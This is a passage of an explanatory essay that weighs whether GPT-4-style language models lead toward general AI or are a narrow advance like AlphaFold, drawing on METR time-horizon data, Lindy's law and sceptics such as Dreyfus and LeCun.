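# Is GPT-4-style progress a path to general AI, or a narrow breakthrough like AlphaFold?

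## AlphaFold, GPT-4 and what is in dispute

AlphaFold and GPT-4 are artificial intelligence systems from the early 2020s. AlphaFold, developed by the London laboratory DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, is a language model, a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions. AlphaFold transformed one branch of biology and has remained a tool for predicting molecular structure. People have disagreed about GPT-4 since its release. Some see it as part of continuing progress towards general AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Others see it as more like AlphaFold, a large success with limited reach.

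Both systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train a network by repeatedly running it on examples, measuring how wrong its output is (the loss), and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The examples and the definition of "wrong" largely determine what the network becomes good at, and AlphaFold and GPT-4 differ most in these two respects.

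### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and knowing the shape helps biologists work out what the protein does. Determining a single shape by experiment takes months to years of work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes the second version of AlphaFold. By then, experimenters had determined the shapes of about 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone had been an open problem for more than fifty years.

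AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's amino-acid sequence, written as a string of letters. Standard tools search databases for the same protein in related organisms and line up the results under the original in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. The table gives clues to the protein's shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. If two distant positions in the chain keep changing together across species, they probably sit side by side once it folds. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that the first AlphaFold already used this pattern. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known structure of a similar protein, if there is one.

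The network then passes information back and forth between two arrays, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids, through 48 successive blocks. Because the distances among any three points must satisfy the triangle inequality, each block is built to update the entry for a pair using the entries that link each of its two amino acids to a third. A final module treats every amino acid as a small rigid body, starts them all at the same spot, and moves and rotates them into place. The network outputs the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is. It feeds its output back in several times to refine the prediction.

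DeepMind trained AlphaFold on data up to April 2018 from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined protein structures. The team also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, then trained a new network on the archive data and the confident predictions together. Training took about a week and a half on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores.

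AlphaFold was tested at CASP, a contest that has run since 1994. Organisers give entrants protein sequences whose structures experimenters are still working out, so nobody can look up the answers. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, while the hard proteins remained intractable. The first AlphaFold won in 2018. At CASP14 in 2020, the redesigned AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. That error is less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reproduces the organisers' summed scores, which were 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

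AlphaFold had a wide reach within biology. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) applied it to nearly all human proteins, at a time when experimental structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023), a cell biologist at Yale, called the achievement extraordinary. He also stressed that it depended on decades of experimentally determined structures, without which AlphaFold would have had little to learn from.

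AlphaFold's limits were also specific. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when the alignment held fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that the system was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with different proteins. They expected a successor to handle such complexes, and later versions did address them. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended prediction to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. This was a real expansion, but it was still limited to predicting where atoms go, and no version has acquired a skill outside molecular structure.

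### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT models all rest on next-word prediction. Strictly speaking the unit is the token, a word or fragment of a word; Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in their review chapter *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness" splitting into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters Θ to make the real next tokens as probable as possible, that is, to maximise

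Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is how many earlier tokens the model can see. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers.

The network that does this is a transformer, a design from 2017. Its central operation is attention, which lets the representation of each token draw on the tokens before it. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the representation of "bat" may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sport, but it loses the animal meaning if "baseball" occurs earlier in the passage. Older networks processed text one word at a time and compressed everything so far into a fixed-size memory. A transformer processes a whole stretch of text at once, which makes training on enormous amounts of text practical.

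GPT-1 appeared in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books (pre-training), then trained it again briefly on labelled examples of each task (fine-tuning). GPT-1 beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 language tasks, but every task still needed its own labelled data and its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

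GPT-2, released in February 2019, was meant to remove that second stage. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, described the AI systems of the day as "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists". They argued that next-word prediction might produce one. A general system must take account of the task as well as the input, and ordinary text often contains the task in words. For example, web pages contain sentences with phrases such as "as they say in French", with the French and its English meaning side by side. A model that predicts such passages well has to some extent learned to translate, even though nobody set it that task. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to. With no task-specific training, it matched or beat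 three of four comparison systems on a reading comprehension test.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3 could perform a task from a description and a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. On most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly with model size, and larger models gained more from the examples. The scaling view grew out of these results. It holds that training larger models on more data, with the same method, improves skills that nobody trained for individually. Brown and colleagues left open whether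 the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern it met in training, and researchers still disagree about this.

GPT-3 was awkward to use because a model that continues text doesn't necessarily follow instructions. It might respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the remedy. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the model, and the team trained a second network to predict their rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model on further prompts, using the second network's score as the reward. Training with rewards instead of correct examples is called reinforcement learning, and this version is called reinforcement learning from human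 feedback. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, grew out of this line of work.

OpenAI released GPT-4, which accepted images as well as text, in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the amount of computation used to train it, but it did report two kinds of result that are relevant here.

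OpenAI knew roughly how well GPT-4 would predict text before building it. It fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c to results from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is used. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, and a similar method worked for most of a set of programming problems. The effect on any particular skill was less certain, and OpenAI conceded that some capabilities remained hard to forecast.

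OpenAI also gave GPT-4 exams written for people, without training it specially for them, and converted its scores into percentiles among human test-takers.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | about 90th | about 10th |
| LSAT (law school entry) | about 88th | about 40th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school entry) | about 99th | about 63rd |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
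| AP Biology (end of high school) | 85th–100th | 62nd–85th |
| AP Calculus BC | 43rd–59th | 0th–7th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4's bar exam result made headlines but has not held up well. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sit the exam in July, and at only the 15th percentile among qualified attorneys on the written parts. In the rest of the table, the same model scored near the top in biology and verbal reasoning and near the bottom in literature essays and competitive programming. That would be an odd mix of results for a person, but AlphaFold could not take any of these exams.

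OpenAI also found that, on average, the base model did as well on the multiple-choice questions as the version tuned with human feedback. So the ability to answer them came from predicting text, and the tuning mostly made that ability easier to use. In the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 invented facts, made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its other skills, and did not learn from experience.

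### What has changed since

Present-day systems differ from GPT-4 in more than parameter count. Developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem and rewards it when it is right. Reasoning models trained this way write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers have also given models tools, such as web search and code execution, and turned them into agents. In an agent, software called a harness repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it chooses and shows it the results. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, in the newsletter Obsolete, judged that GPT-4 would be "dead on arrival" as a new release by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The original GPT-4 could take in about 33,000 tokens at a time, and GPT-5 could take in 400,000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein,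 Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists feats such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

### Common parts, different targets

AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4 have more in common technically than their uses suggest. Both are neural networks that depend on attention, and Jumper and colleagues name attention's success with language as an inspiration for work on proteins. They also adopted a training method used for BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in blanked-out words. AlphaFold learned in part by filling in blanked-out amino acids, and it contains something like a small language model of proteins. The use of attention or neural networks therefore doesn't explain why one system is narrow and the other is perhaps general.

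The training targets differ much more. AlphaFold's designers knew what kind of answer they wanted and could measure error precisely, and they built spatial geometry into the network so that it could learn from limited data. It outputs a list of coordinates and can't be given any other kind of question. The transformer in GPT-4 has no built-in knowledge of subjects such as law or chemistry. It is trained to predict whatever people happened to write, so users can at least give it any task that can be stated and answered in words.

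A model may accept all questions, though, and still answer half of them badly. Next-word prediction is also a single task, as protein folding is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agrees but thinks the task is special. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), reports Agüera y Arcas's view that predicting text well requires knowledge of the world it describes, so a system that masters language can go on to master everything else. In people, however, the two can be separate, and someone who loses their words to brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't divide language from reasoning so cleanly. He may be right about the architecture, but only measurement can show whether skill carries over from one field to another.

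### Three meanings of "on the path"

People who argue about whether GPT-4 was on the path to general AI often have different claims in mind.

The most ambitious claim is that adding compute and data to the current recipe will be enough to produce general AI. How bold this is depends on what counts as the recipe. If it means next-word prediction plus human feedback, as in 2023, nobody will ever test the claim cleanly, because developers have moved on. If it means large transformers trained on whatever signal helps, it includes reasoning models, which makes the claim more plausible and harder to refute. Needing a new paradigm, a change as large as the transformer or deep learning itself, would count against even this looser version. Genewein and colleagues, writing about progress beyond human level, treat scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes, and they allow that the current paradigm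 may reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade.

A more modest claim is that general AI would include a recognisable descendant of GPT-4, along with parts that no one has yet built, such as a way to keep learning after training. But a general system could also use AlphaFold to predict protein structures, and few would say that this puts AlphaFold on the path to general AI. The claim is therefore meaningful only if the language model does a good share of the general work, such as understanding the problem and deciding what to do next.

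The weakest claim is that GPT-4 shares ancestry and resources with a future general system. That system may work quite differently, but GPT-4 will have helped by attracting money, researchers and chips that the eventual method will use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Hardly anyone disputes the claim in this form. But AlphaFold also meets the ancestry condition, since it and GPT-4 both use the attention mechanism, so a person who means only this has not yet disagreed with the sceptics.

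A sceptic who says scaling alone won't produce general AI and an enthusiast who expects language models to be a central part of it can therefore both be right. In practice, they disagree about how much remains to be invented and how long that will take.

### Rival definitions of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is no better defined than the path to it. Musser says the term began with a small group of researchers in the lean years of the 1990s and has since come to cover very different things. Many people now use it to mean intelligence beyond the human level, or consciousness. OpenAI has suggested that its Astra model, released on 3 September 2026, means AGI has arrived or is about to.

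Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. He counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow despite its superhuman arithmetic. On this basis, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. If their definition of AGI is right, GPT-4 was already general AI, and the remaining question is how good a general system can get.

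Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, asks for nearly the opposite. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. By that standard, a model that improves by training on more of the internet with more chips is making little progress, however high it scores. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the field, uses Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. Other proposals avoid a yes-or-no verdict, for example by scoring a system on ten separate human abilities or by measuring the length of the longest tasks it can complete.

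The main merit of the common definition of general AI, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, is that it makes the dispute empirical. But it doesn't specify which people or which tasks. GPT-4's inability to learn from experience, for example, matters little if the tasks are ones a person can finish in an afternoon with all the documents to hand. It may well be decisive if they include doing a job for three years and getting better at it, and a system could then pass every exam in OpenAI's table and still not meet the definition.

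## The case for judging danger by the trend

On 1 May 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had quit Google. Hinton had worked on neural networks since 1972 and had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for that work. He told The New York Times (2023) that AI systems become more dangerous as companies improve them. "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now," he said. "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary."

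Hinton didn't specify which systems he was comparing. But the five years he referred to began in May 2018, a month before GPT-1 appeared, so they cover the whole GPT series up to May 2023. This makes 2018 a sensible starting point for measuring progress.

Hinton was talking about the trend, meaning how fast the best systems are improving, and he made more modest claims about what they can do now. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he told the BBC the next day that chatbots were not more intelligent than people, "as far as I can tell", but soon might be. He said that GPT-4 knew far more than any person but reasoned less well, and he expected its reasoning to improve quickly "given the rate of progress". Pointing out GPT-4's reasoning errors therefore doesn't answer his argument, because he had already acknowledged that it reasoned less well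 than people.

Hinton also had reasons for concern besides extrapolation. One was that copies of a digital system can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports that Hinton also thought the network behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that its learning algorithm might be better than ours. If he is right, there is no particular reason for progress to stop at the human level. Until recently he had thought smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away or more.

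### The argument and the objections to it

Spelled out, the argument from the trend has four premises:

1. AI capability has risen steadily for years.
2. The causes of the rise persist.
3. Dangerous abilities lie further along the same line.
4. Preparing for them takes time.

People who accept all four conclude that society should start preparing while the best systems are still fairly harmless. They think the limitations of today's model are weak evidence about the model of three years from now. Their conclusion doesn't depend on general AI arriving by any particular year, though they often add a forecast. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation might put AI that develops its own successors unaided less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

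The main evidence for a steady rise comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. The tasks mostly involve software, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth in mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling roughly every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the fields.

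Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, disputes this first premise, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of this. Programs score its tasks, few of the tasks punish mistakes, and none involve dealing with other agents. The measurements have also become very noisy at the high end. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released by the American company Anthropic in February 2026, ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

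Noise on this scale makes it hard to tell whether progress sped up in early 2026. It hardly affects the claim that there has been progress, since even five hours is 7,500 times GPT-2's horizon of 2.4 seconds. The lack of realism is more serious, but it would make the trend misleading only if the gap between METR's tasks and real work were growing. If real work were always, say, 30 times harder than the tasks, every point on the graph would move down by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

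Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark projections and real work is growing. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI agents could handle research tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and, after he adjusts for impossible or ambiguous requests, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Benchmark projections were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The length of tasks agents could handle inside OpenAI did rise from June to October 2026, but much more slowly than those projections implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours at 23% in March and 46% in October. These data are strong evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but only weak evidence against a trend.

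The premise that the causes persist is harder to assess, partly because they have already changed once. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses OpenAI figures on how well its models predict text after only the first stage of training, which hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. An optimist can take this as a sign that the trend is resilient, since developers found a second source of improvement when the first slowed. A sceptic can reply that the trend combines two separate processes, and that we can learn little from the first about how long the second will last.

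METR looked for causes in Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, whether the acceleration lasts depends more on money than METR's estimate suggests.

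The disagreement over AlphaFold is mostly about the premise that dangerous abilities lie on the same trend line. AlphaFold's accuracy also rose steeply between 2018 and 2020, but extending that line would have predicted only more accurate protein structures. Marcus makes a similar objection to METR's graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that the graph measures software tasks at a 50% success rate and offers no evidence of a step towards broad superintelligence. He also credits much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had objected in May 2025 that METR's study provides little evidence about general AI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

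How much these objections matter depends on the danger in question. METR's tasks include cybersecurity and machine learning, so continued progress on them could plausibly produce models that can break into computer systems or speed up AI research. A model could do either without being able to follow the plot of a film, one of Marcus's examples of what the graph doesn't test. The trend is much weaker evidence that AI will become able to do most human work.

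A recent case suggests that the visible warning before AI becomes dangerous may be short. This matters because few critics deny that preparation takes time, but those who expect plenty of warning can still justify waiting. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for October, and Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez adds that each faster cycle leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next one.

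### A projection from GPT-4

Anyone who judges danger by today's best system is in effect forecasting that nothing will change. One can test that forecast against the trend on past data. Suppose someone in March 2023 had METR's measurements for the models released by then. *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces METR's early data, gives 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019), 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 (May 2020) and 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5 (March 2022). METR (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4.

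Exponential growth becomes a straight line if one plots the logarithm of the horizon against time:

log₂ h(t) = a + t/D

Here h is the horizon, t is the time in days, a is a constant and D is the doubling time. A least-squares fit to the four models gives a doubling time of about 243 days, or eight months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, 986 days after GPT-4. The horizon should have doubled 986/243 ≈ 4.05 times by then, to 3.5 × 2^4.05 ≈ 58 minutes, but METR measured 320 minutes.

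| Forecast from data up to GPT-4 | Horizon in November 2025 | Compared with 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 minutes | 91 times too short |
| Same number of minutes added each year as from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | about 6 minutes | about 55 times too short |
| Doubling every 243 days (all four models) | about 58 minutes | 5.5 times too short |
| Doubling every 144 days (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only) | about 407 minutes | 1.3 times too long |

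Projecting the trend worked far better than assuming no change, but the forecast was still much too low. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times in the period, rather than the projected four. Even the bottom of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5, 170 minutes, is about three times the projection. Growth had sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already put the doubling time that August at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Someone relying on the older trend would have prepared too slowly.

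The table also shows how much a forecast depends on the forecaster's choices. Hinton spoke of taking the difference and carrying it forwards, which taken literally means adding the same amount again. That predicts very little growth on this measure, so the argument needs growth by a constant factor. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. With only four models, the choice of period matters nearly as much as the choice between linear and exponential growth. The most accurate forecast in the table rests on two data points, and nobody in 2023 could have known which two to use.

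There are other reasons to treat the exercise as a rough check. METR didn't publish its method until 2025, so no one could have made this projection at the time, and the measure may have attracted interest partly because its trend is so clean. METR also never retested the three oldest models on its 2026 set of tasks. On the older set, GPT-4 scores 5.4 minutes, the projection is about 113 minutes, and the measured value is 289, so the projection is too short by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 5.5. The 320-minute figure is provisional too, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing it. The forecast of no change is still more than 50 times too short on either set of tasks.

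### Lindy's law

A trend that held until 2025 may still be about to end. People often respond to AI forecasts by saying that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", meaning S-shaped curves that look exponential at first and then flatten. The blogger Scott Alexander answered this argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He agrees that no process grows forever, but points out that growth needn't stop when somebody predicts it will. Year after year, forecasters expected the spread of solar power to level off, but it continued. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a sigmoid to METR's data, but the curve failed at the next model release. Alexander also gives the example of airspeed records, which did flatten. They rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to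 pay for the next generation.

He says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For anyone who doesn't, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing how long ago it last erupted. An eruption within the next hour is likely if the sign reads ten minutes, but would be an astonishing coincidence if it reads 100,000 years.

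The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the process at a random moment in its life. Let t be its age now and T its total lifetime, so that the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as t/T being at most t/(t + s). Therefore

P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the formula gives one half, so the median remaining life equals the age so far. (The average, which Alexander refers to instead, is infinite under this formula because very long lifetimes remain too likely.) He takes the AI trend to be seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or about 22%. The formula describes a Pareto distribution, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what assuming one means in the case of AI.

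The age of seven years assumes that large-scale training began in 2019, a date Alexander himself calls somewhat arbitrary. METR's series also begins in 2019, but only because GPT-2 is the oldest model in it. Other starting dates give quite different answers.

| Assumed start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's image-recognition network (2012) | 14 years | 13% |
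| GPT-1 (2018) | 8 years | 20% |
| Large-scale training (2019) | 7 years | 22% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3 years | 40% |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (December 2024) | 1.4 years | 59% |

Lindy's law doesn't determine which row of the table to use. People who see deep learning as one long process will use the top, while those who think reasoning models began something new will use the bottom. It is also doubtful that we are observing the trend at a random moment, since people began to ask how long it would last only after it had become spectacular.

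The rule is also rather badly suited to trends driven by investment. Under the formula, the risk that a trend ends in the coming year is one in eight after seven years and one in fifteen after fourteen, which makes older trends look safer. But when spending grows much faster than the economy, each year of growth brings it closer to the limit of what anyone can pay, so the risk should rise as the trend ages.

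Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending would be about six times higher after two more years, which is expensive but conceivable, and about 600 times higher after seven, Lindy's median. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that hundreds of billions of dollars have already gone into data centres and chips. Even from a base of $200 billion, a 600-fold increase comes to $120 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Lindy's law may give a reasonable answer for the next two years, but its median can't be right for any trend that needs spending to keep growing this fast.

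However, capability could keep rising after spending slows if better methods or AI-assisted research made up the difference. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Exponential trends can also last for decades, as Moore's law did. The number of components on a computer chip doubled regularly for more than 50 years. Someone applying Lindy's law when the trend was seven years old would have given it a 14% chance of lasting 50. But Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so we can't use it to estimate how often trends last that long.

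### The demand for an explicit model

Alexander presents Lindy's law as a fallback for people who distrust detailed forecasts. He mainly challenges critics who say that AI will never reach some frightening level. If they claim to understand the process, he asks for their model of when growth will stop. He also asks whether they have estimated how fast companies can build data centres and how fast algorithms improve, and whether they can identify errors in existing models, such as the one from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If they have no model, he argues, they are treating AI as a black box and should explain why they don't accept Lindy's law.

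This is a good reply to the slogan about sigmoids. The spending arithmetic above is a start on the kind of model he asks for, but it is crude because it leaves out improvements in method. Critics can't get a better model from METR's graph. The standard sigmoid is the logistic curve, h(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and t₀ is when growth starts to slow. Well before t₀, the curve is nearly identical to the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the slowdown one doubling time later leaves that early part unchanged. Data from before a slowdown therefore fit a low ceiling reached soon about as well as a high ceiling reached later, which is why METR doesn't fit logistic curves.

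The graph doesn't show that the ceiling is far away either, so anyone who uses it to predict general AI by a certain date also needs an explicit model. Alexander's demand doesn't apply to every critic, though. Marcus could accept that coding horizons will keep doubling for another seven years and still deny that the result would be general AI, because he mainly disputes that progress in coding carries over to everything else.

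## The case that language models are a narrow advance

Marcus's objection that progress in coding may not carry over to everything else follows an old line of argument. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, concluded that computers could translate well only when the text was simple or had been artificially restricted. He thought his colleagues' optimism rested on "the fallacy of the first step", the assumption that once a computer can do something badly, it will soon do it well. He believed that this improvement usually takes much longer than getting a computer to do the task at all.

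The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the point from a single task to AI as a whole. He described a belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their earliest programs, which makes even a trivial advance look like progress (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this belief helps to explain why AI has swung between optimism and disappointment since the 1950s. She notes that people greeted IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-playing system Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards something much larger.

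The monkey does get higher, so the fallacy is compatible with a steep and well-measured trend. The mistake is to assume that general or dangerous abilities lie further along the same line. A rising score is evidence of approaching general AI only if there is some reason to connect the two. But the lack of a guarantee isn't evidence that the path is blocked, and critics who claimed it was have sometimes been wrong. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), which attacked Dreyfus's arguments, included a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Yet Deep Blue also supported Dreyfus's broader claim, since mastering chess brought it no other ability.

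### The earlier successes

Sceptics often group GPT-4 with Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. In *AGI Progress Report*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng recalls IBM promising in 2011 that Watson's technology would apply to "all sorts of applications in the world". He thinks Watson and AlphaGo led people to overestimate the technology behind them, and that language models are having the same effect. He compares language models' superhuman abilities to a calculator's, and guesses that a year of exciting progress was one year of a journey towards general AI that might take 50 or 100 years.

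The designers of the four older systems chose a task for each one, and the finished system could do only that task or close relatives of it. DeepMind later applied a method descended from AlphaGo's, called MuZero, to 57 Atari video games, but the resulting system couldn't have played a 58th without more training. So the method was fairly general even though each trained system was narrow. GPT-4 doesn't belong in the group by this test, because a single trained model took exams in law, biology and calculus that nobody had specially prepared it for.

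IBM's Watson is a reason to doubt that GPT-4's breadth makes it general. Watson also took questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, but people could infer little from its success at a quiz about what else it could do. A sceptic can also argue that GPT-4's breadth comes from the breadth of its training text. On this account, GPT-4 is good at law and biology because it was trained on a great many examples, as AlphaFold was with proteins, and it looks general only because people have written about nearly everything.

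The record of past disappointments can't decide between these readings, because until someone builds general AI, every system hailed as a step towards it will count as having fallen short. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate the chance of a first success after n failures, gives 1/(n + 2). With the four systems above, the next candidate's chance is one in six. If we add the perceptron of 1958, the expert systems of the 1980s and Japan's Fifth Generation project, all of which Mitchell describes as disappointments, it falls to one in nine. Both numbers depend on who draws up the list, so neither deserves much trust. The rule does suggest starting out doubtful, but not too doubtful to be persuaded by evidence about how language models work.

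### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun has made the best-known technical arguments against language models. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found the company AMI Labs. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said intelligent systems need to understand the physical world, retain memories, reason and plan. He said language models could do none of these things, or only in a very primitive way.

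One of his arguments concerns the way these models write, one token at a time, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, that these errors are independent, and that the model never gets back on track. An answer of n tokens then stays reasonable with probability

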